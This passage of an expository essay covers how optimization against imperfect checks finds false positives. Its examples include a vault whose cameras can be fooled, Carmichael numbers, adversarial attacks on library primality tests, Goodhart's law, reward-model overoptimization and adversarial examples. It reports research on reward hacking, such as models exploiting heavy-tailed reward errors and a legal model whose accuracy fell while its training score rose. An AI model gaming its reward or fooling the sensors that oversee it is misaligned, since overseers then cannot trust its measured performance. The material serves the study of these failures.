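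The most likely cause of a false agreement, in which every sensor reports that a lost diamond is safe, can change suddenly as sensors are added. Suppose that each sensor has an independent 1% chance of missing the loss, and that one in ten million of the plans that lose the diamond takes a single action that fools every sensor. With three sensors, the probability that all of them miss the loss by coincidence is one in a million, and coincidence accounts for 91% of false agreements. A fourth sensor cuts that probability to one in a hundred million, so the single action accounts for 91%. With a fifth, it accounts for 99.9%. An owner who studied false agreements in the three-sensor vault would have seen mostly coincidences, and would have learned very little about how the five-sensor vault fails.

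We can estimate $f$ without listing every way of fooling the sensors. The probability of any one way is a lower bound on $f$, and the bound is often close if that way is the most likely one. A pass filter accepts all false agreements equally, so it preserves their proportions, and the most likely kind in the base distribution is also the most likely kind in the chosen plan. But if we overlook a way that is more likely than the ones we considered, the estimate will be too low, possibly by a large factor.

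### Numbers that pass for primes

The values of $f$ and $g$ are guesses for a vault, but mathematicians have counted them for prime numbers. Each base $a$ in the Fermat test works like a separate sensor for whether $n$ is prime, and the Carmichael numbers fool all of them.

A Carmichael number passes the Fermat test for every base for the same reason. The smallest one is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. By Fermat's little theorem, if $p$ is prime and does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$. Here $p-1$ is 2, 10 or 16, and all three divide 560. So $a^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 for each of the three primes, and $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. (If one of the primes does divide $a$, both remainders are zero.) Since this is true for 3, 11 and 17, it is true for their product, and 561 passes. Korselt's criterion gives the general rule that a composite $n$ is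 a Carmichael number exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for every prime $p$ that divides $n$. The rule doesn't depend on $a$, so trying more bases doesn't help.

People have tabulated these numbers for over a century. The counts below come from *The Carmichael numbers up to $10^{16}$*, *Advances in Tabulating Carmichael Numbers* (Shallue and Webster, 2024) and, for the largest range, *The Prime Wavelet Tree* (Gupta, Webster and Webster, 2026).

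| Numbers below | Primes | Carmichael numbers | Primes per Carmichael number |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{6}$ | 78,498 | 43 | 1,800 |
| $10^{10}$ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 1,547 | 290,000 |
| $10^{16}$ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 246,683 | 1.1 billion |
| $10^{22}$ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 49,679,870 | 4 trillion |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.8 × 10²² | 308,279,939 | 60 trillion |

The last column is $g/f$ for a search that picks numbers at random and keeps those that pass for every base. These sensors are very reliable by the standards of any camera or test suite, and they become more reliable as the numbers grow.

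But the table is a poor guide to very large numbers. Up to $10^{24}$, the count of Carmichael numbers below $B$ is close to $B^{0.35}$. Shallue and Webster recount a disagreement about what happens further out. Daniel Shanks relied on the data, while Paul Erdős argued from a method of constructing Carmichael numbers that the count must eventually exceed $B$ raised to any power below 1, such as $B^{0.99}$. Most specialists now side with Erdős, although the tables stop far short of the range where his prediction would start to show. If he is right, primes would still outnumber Carmichael numbers by a growing factor, but that factor would be far smaller than the trend in the table would imply.

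An extra requirement can undo this, as Christiano's argument about the Fermat test showed. By the rule for odds, Carmichael numbers must meet the requirement more often than primes do, by a factor comparable to the last column of the table. Even mild requirements can raise the false share. Korselt's criterion makes $n-1$ a multiple of several other numbers when $n$ is a Carmichael number, so $n-1$ tends to have many small factors. Of the 16 Carmichael numbers below 100,000, eight have $n-1$ divisible by 36, compared with about one prime in twelve. Requiring this property of candidates in this range would raise the false share among those that pass the Fermat test from about one in 600 to one in 100.

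Other requirements rule out every prime, and it may not be obvious which ones do. Suppose someone wants a prime above 2 that is one more than a perfect cube. No such prime exists, because $m^3+1$ always factors as $(m+1)(m^2-m+1)$, though the request sounds no stranger than the first one. A search that relies on the Fermat test will reject every candidate until $12^3+1 = 1729$, which passes for every base. The next number it accepts is $36^3+1 = 46{,}657$, another Carmichael number. Someone who had not noticed the factorization would see a long search produce a rare apparent success, with the same reading from every sensor.

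### When someone else picks the number

Better tests, such as Miller–Rabin, which most cryptographic software uses, can tell primes from Carmichael numbers. Miller–Rabin works because, modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1. The test writes $n-1$ as $2^e d$ with $d$ odd, computes $a^d$ modulo $n$ for a chosen base $a$, and squares the result repeatedly. If $n$ is prime, the sequence either starts at 1 or reaches −1 on the way. For $n = 561$ and $a = 2$, it runs 263, 166, 67, 1. Since 67 squares to 1 but is neither 1 nor −1 modulo 561, 561 is composite.

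No composite above 9 can pass the Miller–Rabin test for more than a quarter of its possible bases. If the software tries $t$ random bases, any such composite, including a Carmichael number, passes with probability at most $(1/4)^t$. Trying 40 bases reduces this bound to $2^{-80}$, a common target in cryptography.

Forty rounds are slow and, for random numbers, unnecessary, because a typical large composite fails the test for nearly every base. A 1993 theorem by Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance bounds the probability that a random odd number is composite given that it has passed $t$ rounds. That probability is the false share $f/(f+g)$, with random odd numbers as the base distribution. Albrecht and colleagues found in 2018 that OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source cryptographic library, relied on such average-case estimates. By default, it ran only two rounds on numbers of 1,300 bits or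 more, with a documented error probability below $2^{-80}$.

The same test fails far more often when the numbers are constructed to fool it than when they are drawn at random. If $x$ is odd and both $2x+1$ and $4x+1$ are prime, their product passes the test for almost exactly a quarter of all bases, the worst case the theory allows. Such products are easy to construct but hardly ever turn up at random. OpenSSL's two rounds of testing accepted them with probability 1/16, about $10^{23}$ times the documented error rate for random numbers.

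Other libraries did worse, because an attacker could tell in advance which bases they would use:

| Library | How it chose bases | Documented error | Highest error achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | at random, but few of them | below $2^{-80}$ | 1/16 |
| GNU GMP | from a generator that always started in the same state | $(1/4)^t$ | 100% for up to 15 rounds |
| Mini-GMP | from a fixed formula, $x^2+x+41$ | $(1/4)^t$ | 100% for up to 101 rounds |
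| JSBN | at random from the primes below 1,000 | below $(1/2)^t$ | 100% |
| LibTomMath | in order from a list of 256 primes | $(1/4)^t$ | 100% |

Cryptlib, LibTomCrypt and WolfSSL also accepted some composites every time.

The attack on GNU GMP, a popular library for arithmetic with very large numbers, is a small version of the vault problem. The bases in GMP's primality test looked random but depended only on the number under test, so each number would either always pass or always fail. A product of the form above had about a $(1/4)^{15}$ chance of passing 15 rounds, or about one in a billion. Albrecht and colleagues tried one candidate after another, choosing $x$ so that more of the candidates would be usable. After 3.87 years of processor time, they found a 1,024-bit composite that always passed GMP's test.

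JSBN, a JavaScript library, did pick its bases unpredictably, but from a list of only 168 primes. An older construction by François Arnault produces composites that pass for every prime on a given list, whichever ones the software picks. Grantham, Shallue and Webster (2026), in *Constructing Large Euler Pseudoprimes through Carmichael Products*, built a composite that passes the Solovay–Strassen test, a relative of Miller–Rabin, for every base up to 1,172,819. They started from Carmichael numbers for which the test comes down to a sign for each base, where plus means the number passes and minus shows that it is composite. Signs multiply, so if two numbers both have a minus for some base, their product has a plus, and a suitable choice of factors gives a plus for every base on the list. Yet the finished number passes for only half of all the bases that share no factor with it, so testing twenty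 bases chosen at random from the full range would expose it with a probability of 99.9999%.

Random bases restore the guarantee because the bound of one quarter holds for every composite separately. The bound doesn't depend on the base distribution, so it doesn't matter where the number came from or how hard someone searched for it, as long as the software draws its bases afterwards and the attacker can't predict them. A malicious server might send only composites, so that $g$ is zero and any number that passes is a false positive. But it would need about $2^{80}$ attempts to get one past 40 random rounds. Against OpenSSL's two rounds it would need about 16, and some applications silently reject a bad number and let the server send another. Albrecht and colleagues therefore recommend that libraries assume the worst case unless the user says the input is random. Massimo and Paterson later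 took a similar approach in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, designing a test that takes only the number as input and has a guarantee that covers all inputs.

Extra requirements can also help the defender. When OpenSSL checks the parameters for a key exchange, it requires both $q$ and $2q+1$ to be prime. If $q$ is one of the constructed products, $2q+1$ is always divisible by 3. This rules out all of those products, and the weakness did not lead to a practical attack on the key exchange. By contrast, requiring a number to be one more than a cube removed all the primes but kept some of the composites that pass the test.

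Choosing checks at random helps only if most of the possible checks would expose any given impostor. A theorem guarantees this for Miller–Rabin but not for the Fermat test, where random bases don't help against a Carmichael number because it passes for all of them. No such theorem covers cameras either. An owner who inspects a few of a thousand cameras at random will probably catch a plan that fooled only some of them, but will miss a plan that froze the computer behind them all.

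## What happens when the search maximizes a score

With a pass filter, a longer search is more likely to find a passing plan, but the share of passing plans that are false stays the same. Many searches instead score every plan and keep the highest-scoring one. Developers often use reward models this way, and the vault would work this way too if its owner asked for the most convincing footage instead of any footage that looks good.

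Best-of-$n$ acts like a pass filter whose pass mark rises with $n$. The winner typically comes from the top 1% of scores with 100 candidates, and from the top 0.0001% with a million. Both $f$ and $g$ shrink as the mark rises, but they may shrink at different rates. If false plans are rare in the top 1% but common in the top 0.0001%, a stronger search makes the outcome worse.

To see when this happens, we can write the score as

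$$U = V + X,$$

where $V$ is the plan's true value and $X$ is the error. $U$ is a *proxy score*, a graded measure of success that the search maximizes in place of the true goal. A plan with a high $U$ and a low $V$ is the graded version of a false agreement.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the *regressional* kind, selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. In the *extremal* kind, the search reaches a region where the score no longer tracks the goal as it did before. In the *causal* kind, someone changes the score without affecting the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades. In the *adversarial* kind, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends, like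 the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The regressional kind is the mildest and the hardest to avoid. Suppose three plans are all worth zero, and the owner's estimate of each has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an owner who picks that plan should expect to be disappointed. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It is weaker when the plans' true values are further apart, which still held after they corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007.

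If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal with mean zero, the average value of a plan with score $u$ is

$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

When the true value and the error have equal variances, half of any score is error on average. A plan that scores 6 is worth 3 on average, and a plan that scores 5 is worth 2.5, so a stronger search never lowers the expected value of the chosen plan. An owner who knows the variances can halve every score, which is the kind of Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend.

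Maximizing a score can do harm through an extremal failure, where a relation that held over ordinary values breaks in the region the search moves to. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. One is that the score was only an approximation, good enough over the range where people checked it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) suggest answer length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Suppose an answer of $L$ hundred words is worth $L - 0.05L^2$, and a reward model has learned from answers of up to 200 words. In that range the squared term reduces the value by at most a tenth, so a model that just counts words fits well. But the true value peaks at 1,000 words, falls to zero at 2,000, and reaches −15 at 3,000, while the score keeps rising.

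The other way is a change of regime, in which the score is right in one region and wrong in another. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so in the worst storms its readings no longer have their usual relation to damage. In the vault, footage of a diamond is good evidence when a plan only moves doors and locks, but worthless when it touches the cable behind the camera. More footage from ordinary plans wouldn't reveal the problem, because those plans never touch the cable.

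### Which term makes the score high

Whether an extreme score comes from value or error depends on their *tails*. The tail of a quantity $X$ describes how quickly the chance that $X$ exceeds $x$ shrinks as $x$ grows. A tail is *heavy* if this chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{tx}P(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$. Financial returns have heavy tails, unlike normal distributions, which are light-tailed.

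Suppose $V$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of $V$. We compare two distributions for the error. The first is the same normal distribution as $V$. The second is Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks much like the normal near the middle but has a heavy tail. Among plans that score 10, an even split (5 from value and 5 from error) is about 70 billion times as likely as no value and an error of 10 if the error is normal. If the error is heavy-tailed, no value and an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as the even split.

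This happens because each extra unit of a normal variable is harder to come by than the last, so a high total most likely comes from both terms. For a heavy-tailed variable, extra units get easier to come by, and the likeliest way to a high total is one enormous error. The average value of a plan then depends on its score as follows:

| Score | Average value, normal error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
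|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, value peaks at a score of a little over 3 and then falls back towards zero, the average for random plans. A search also quickly reaches scores where value has fallen, because about one plan in 900 scores above 10, compared with one in 1.3 trillion when the error is normal.

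Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose a search accepts any plan with a score above $t$, and value and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above) and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as $t$ rises, the average value of the accepted plans returns to what it was before any selection. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the average value instead rises without limit.

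Their other theorems concern training a language model to earn a high reward. Developers usually add a penalty on the model's KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep it where the reward is accurate. If the reward is heavy-tailed, the penalty doesn't guarantee this. No matter how high the target reward or how small the KL limit, there is a model that exceeds the target while staying within the limit. The proof constructs one by moving a little probability to outputs with extremely high rewards.

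For example, suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A model could give outputs scoring above a million a total probability of one in 10,000 and otherwise behave as before. This would raise its average score by about 150, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. If the score were normally distributed, raising its average by 150 standard deviations would take at least 11,250 nats. Since the model behaves as before 99.99% of the time, the average value of its outputs hardly changes if value is light-tailed. Best-of-$n$ would need at least $10^{14}$ draws to make the high-scoring outputs this likely.

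With light tails, a small KL budget allows only a small gain in score. If the error is also independent of the value, and the value is unbounded, then relaxing the penalty makes the value of the best-scoring model rise without limit.

The heavy-tailed result shows that bad models exist within the budget, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a penalty may well raise the KL divergence and the value together. They worry more about developers fixing the KL divergence at a set level. In that case, they expect value to end up near where it started, because making a rare hack more extreme uses almost none of the budget, while making typical answers better uses it up.

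### Are the tails of real reward models heavy?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that the chat model Llama 7B had generated. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

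Random samples provide little information about extreme scores, so the researchers also ran a search that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored about 2.2, and Llama would almost never write it (its log-probability was about −1,340). A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama, yet its average score would be less than 0.03 higher. The gains described in the theorem, by contrast, require little KL divergence.

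These results are mildly reassuring, but they can't rule out a heavy tail that begins beyond one output in 16,000, or high scores that a better search would find. They also describe the score rather than the error, although a light-tailed score would usually mean a light-tailed error. More importantly, the good outcome requires the error to be independent of the value, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice it isn't.

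They give an example of how much this matters. Let value be normal, and let the error be zero except when the value lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a larger spread. The error is light-tailed, and it averages zero at every level of value. But nearly all very high scores come from mediocre plans with lucky errors, so a stronger search stops finding better plans. (Kwa and colleagues say that the average value tends to zero. It actually tends to 1, but their point stands.)

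In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that the tail of the error determines whether heavy optimization is merely useless for the goal or harmful. They also assumed independence. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption and work through two cases.

In the first, value and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. The average value of plans that score above a high mark $u$ is then about

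$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,u.$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that value varies more than error, which makes this coefficient positive. Value then keeps rising with the score, even though the score becomes less and less useful for telling which of the selected plans is better. They call this benign. Without their assumption, the coefficient can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, each extra point of score lowers value by a quarter of a point on average. But for jointly normal variables the relation is the same straight line everywhere, so someone who checked ordinary plans would see this decline too, and an extremal failure can't happen.

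In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the value is small. Value then falls to its minimum as the score rises, and it falls *faster* when the error's tail is lighter. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, plans scoring above 100 have an average value of about one in 10,000. If the chance is $1/x^3$, their average value is about one in a million. So we need to know which plans large errors occur on, as well as how often they occur.

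### Curves that rise and fall

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Collecting as many human judgments as they needed was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its score as the true value. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then maximized the smaller models' scores, using either best-of-$n$ or reinforcement learning (training that repeatedly adjusts a model towards higher-scoring outputs), and tracked the gold score.

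The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. According to the first formula, best-of-$n$ loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence at which they peak. According to the second, reinforcement learning loses them at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

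Reward models with more parameters or more data did better. Optimizing a larger language model against the same reward model did not make the problem worse. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, and a KL penalty helped no more than stopping early. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the true score mainly to extremal failure, because regressional failure alone can't cause it. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure and warned against extrapolating to stronger ones.

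Their result seems to conflict with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured, because light-tailed, independent errors should not produce a fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent, though OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

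### When the fall comes, and how far it goes

Optimizing an imperfect score doesn't always make the true reward fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks them correctly, so best-of-$n$ picks the same output as it would with the true score. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimized imperfect rewards in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

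They explain the fall with geometry instead of tails. A walker wants to go north but has a compass that points north-east. She makes progress until she meets a fence that runs 30 degrees south of east. Following the fence still takes her further in the compass's direction, but it also takes her south. In their environments, north is the true reward, the compass's direction is the proxy reward, and the fence is a limit on what a policy can achieve. A fall is less likely when the angle between the rewards is smaller, and more likely with more optimization, because the walker has time to meet more fences.

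In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four shapes that the true-value curve can take under best-of-$n$. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem rules out anything more complicated, but this is only right if value changes direction at most once as the score increases. Suppose plans are worthless below the 90th percentile of score, good from the 90th to the 99th, worthless from the 99th to the 99.99th, and good above that. Best-of-$n$ then picks a good plan 71% of the time at $n = 25$, 6% at $n = 500$ and 99% at $n = 50{,}000$. A developer therefore can't safely extrapolate from the part of the curve seen so far.

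The fall can start early even if the score is right for almost all responses. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the score misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. By $n = 50$, best-of-$n$ already did noticeably worse than a rule that spread its choice over several high scorers. We should expect this, because the best of 50 draws comes from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

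More data delays the fall in true value, but the delay grows slowly as data is added. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-$n$ up to 8,192. The peak true value grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. In the paper's theory, which assumes normally distributed values, the best possible gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To double the gain, a developer would have to raise the number of comparisons to about its fourth power.

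Recent work still finds rise-and-fall curves. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found one for best-of-$n$ on school mathematics problems. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal if the goal is to win pairwise comparisons, but too large an $n$ can still do harm.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on legal reasoning did not rise in the early checkpoints. On 84 test questions, it fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the model's training score rose. By the end of training, the model had lost 43 percentage points on a larger test set, and its answers contained more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007 nats. This is probably an average per token, because a shift of 0.007 nats over whole answers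 could change accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, and the observed drop was 17.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment very well and maximizes a fixed score that depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, the result is almost certain to be catastrophic unless the designers have put an impractically large amount of information into the score. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and a suitably limited agent does valuable work. The conclusion depends heavily on one of those conditions, that maximizing an arbitrary objective would end far worse than acting with no particular aim. That condition is plausible for an agent that can make large changes to the world, but much less so for one that can only choose between chat replies.

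In a robot experiment, errors in the score did modest harm on average and severe harm in one group of tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot model propose $N$ short sequences of actions. A physics simulator with deliberate errors scored each sequence for safety and progress, and the simulated robot carried out the one with the best score. Over 60 tasks, the robot finished safely 43.8% of the time with $N = 1$ and 47.0% with $N = 75$, compared with 49.8% when the simulator had no errors. But in one group of tasks, which the researchers chose because it showed the problem, safe completion fell from 82% at $N = 30$ to 70% at $N = 75$.

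Khattar and colleagues also added a pass filter that removed every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The search then chose the remaining action with the most predicted progress. Unsafe actions got through in 95 decisions with $N = 5$ and in 161 with $N = 75$. Part of the increase may come from decisions where none of the first five candidates passed. But progress and safety can conflict in these tasks, so among the actions that look safe, the one with the most predicted progress may be more likely to be unsafe. A longer search leaves the mix of safe and unsafe plans that get through a pass filter unchanged only if the search is equally likely to choose any plan that passes.

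## Adversarial examples: searching directly for a sensor's errors

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make image classifiers misclassify every picture they tried by changing each picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. This was puzzling because the same classifiers did well on pictures they hadn't been trained on. They suggested that such *adversarial examples* are extremely improbable, so a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to nearly every picture in it. In the same way, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as we like.

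In this case, the classifier is the sensor and ordinary pictures are its base distribution. Best-of-$n$ can only find errors that turn up among its draws. Szegedy and colleagues instead used an optimizer to search directly for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label. On handwritten digits, such changes reduced accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

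### The half-space formula

Szegedy and colleagues admitted that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that we should expect errors this close to a picture, given how often the classifier misreads noisy copies of it. Suppose the classifier correctly reads a picture made of $n$ numbers, and its errors fill the half-space beyond a plane at distance $d$ from the picture. We add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number.

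1. We can split the noise into one component that points straight at the plane and $n-1$ components that run parallel to it. Only the first can carry the picture across.
2. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so this component is also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $n$ is.
3. The picture crosses the plane if the component exceeds $d$. The probability of this is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.
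4. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, $n$, but the noise moves the picture by about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which grows with $n$. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 3,072 numbers each, so the noise typically moves one by 5.54, or 24 times the distance to the nearest error. In three dimensions, it would move a picture by about 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

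The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At one error in a billion noisy copies, the distance is only 0.60. For the nearest error to be as far away as a typical noisy copy, the error rate would have to be about $10^{-669}$.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures. For each picture, they found the noise level at which the network misread 1% of noisy copies. They then looked for the nearest error with a gradient search, which repeatedly makes the small change that increases the network's error fastest. For most pictures, the distance to the nearest error was close to what the formula predicted, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy pictures. The largest departure was in a network given *adversarial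 training*, which adds attacked pictures to the training data. Its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted from its error rate in noise.

The formula applies to only one kind of error at a time. In one test, a network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, the search found a picture at 0.024 that the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur.

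If the network misreads a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, and $\mu$ is less than half, a theorem guarantees that at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary is the best case because it keeps the errors as far from a typical noisy copy as that error rate allows. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit, so they could become much more robust on noisy pictures only by misreading fewer of them.

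The theorem doesn't cover the original picture, which could be in a small region without errors. Something like this happened with one network adversarially trained to read handwritten digits. It resisted small deliberate changes, but it read only 78% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary network.

### Errors that noise does not find

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, start from the same flat boundary and seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that noise is nearly useless for detecting nearby errors. They draw random changes of length at most $\delta$ and prove that the chance of crossing a boundary at distance $\epsilon$ is at most

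$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

If $\delta$ is five times $\epsilon$, this shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. For a CIFAR-10 picture it is about 3 in $10^{28}$.

The two results agree once we allow for how each measures noise. Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the change, while Ford and colleagues fix the noise in each pixel, so that its total length grows with $\sqrt{n}$. If we put $\delta = \sigma\sqrt{n}$ into the bound, it approaches $\frac12 e^{-\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2}$, which no longer depends on $n$. The half-space formula gives the following error rates for a picture with 3,072 numbers:

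| Length of the noise, compared with the distance to the nearest error | Share of noisy copies misread |
|---|---|
| 24 times | 1 in 100 |
| 10 times | 1 in 70 million |
| 5 times | about 1 in $10^{28}$ |
| 2 times | about 1 in $10^{169}$ |

The errors and the boundary are the same in every row, but a tester will see errors regularly with very strong noise and never with noise a fifth as strong.

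Sutton and colleagues also show that a classifier can be accurate, easy to attack and apparently stable at the same time. Suppose two classes of points evenly fill two balls of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, with centres 0.1 apart. The classifier separates them with a plane halfway between the centres. Almost every point is on its own side of the plane, about 0.05 from it, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Their theorems give an error rate below 2 in a million. A well-aimed change of length 0.1 fools the classifier on all but about 2 points in a million, whereas a random change of up to that length fools it at most about 3 times in 100,000. The aimed change is easy to find because the gradient points straight at the plane.

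Noise rarely exposes the errors because a gap separates typical points from the boundary. When Sutton and colleagues removed the gap by using two half-balls that touch, the chance that noise would expose an error no longer vanished in high dimensions. But a classifier without a gap would be undesirable, since it would be unreliable on slightly noisy inputs.

In experiments with pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the networks classified about 96% of test pictures correctly, but a small deliberate change could fool them on about 90%. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each of the vulnerable pictures. Random changes up to twice as large as the deliberate one fooled the network at least once on 0.17% of these pictures. That share rose to 2.6% at five times the size and 41% at ten times.

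These figures are small for such strong noise, but much larger than a flat boundary would produce. At ten times the length, 2,000 tries would succeed on only about 0.003% of pictures if the boundary were flat. The boundaries may curve towards the pictures, or the simple attack may have missed nearer errors. If the nearest error was half as far away as the one the attack found, about one noisy copy in 360 would cross a flat boundary, and 2,000 tries would nearly always find an error.

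### From average error rates to the worst case

If noise causes errors often enough to count, the half-space formula gives a rough distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues used this link between error rate and distance to check defences against adversarial examples. Several published defences had made the gradient search fail without removing the errors. None of them improved accuracy in noise, so their designers could have noticed the problem by testing for that.

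A test that finds no errors is much less informative. If a network reads 1,000 noisy copies correctly at $\sigma = 0.1$, we can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 0.3%. With a flat boundary, this puts the nearest error at least 0.27 away. A million correct readings would raise that minimum distance only to 0.45. If the noise is no longer than the changes an attacker would make, we would expect a clean result whether or not there are errors nearby, so it is hardly evidence that there are none. Repeating the test cannot solve this problem, but sampling methods designed for rare events can do better than plain noise.

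A best-of-$n$ search that drew noisy copies would need about $10^{28}$ draws to find an error of the kind in the third row of the table. Ford and colleagues' gradient searches, which don't draw at random, took 100 or 200 steps. Kwa and colleagues' token search likewise reached a sequence that Llama would almost never write. So a very low error rate among ordinary inputs protects an owner against a search that samples those inputs, but not against one that can follow the sensor's gradient.

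### Keeping the search among natural inputs

Most small changes to a photograph's pixels produce an image that no camera would record. If adversarial examples are mainly images of this sort, a search restricted to natural inputs should find far fewer of them. This is hard to check on photographs because nobody can say exactly which images are natural.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoids this problem by using an invented task. A program draws a curve from a list of random numbers, and a network has to classify whether the curve crosses itself. The natural *manifold* is the set of pictures the program can draw, and the program can compute the right answer for each one. After training on 66 million pictures, the network was right 98.75% of the time.

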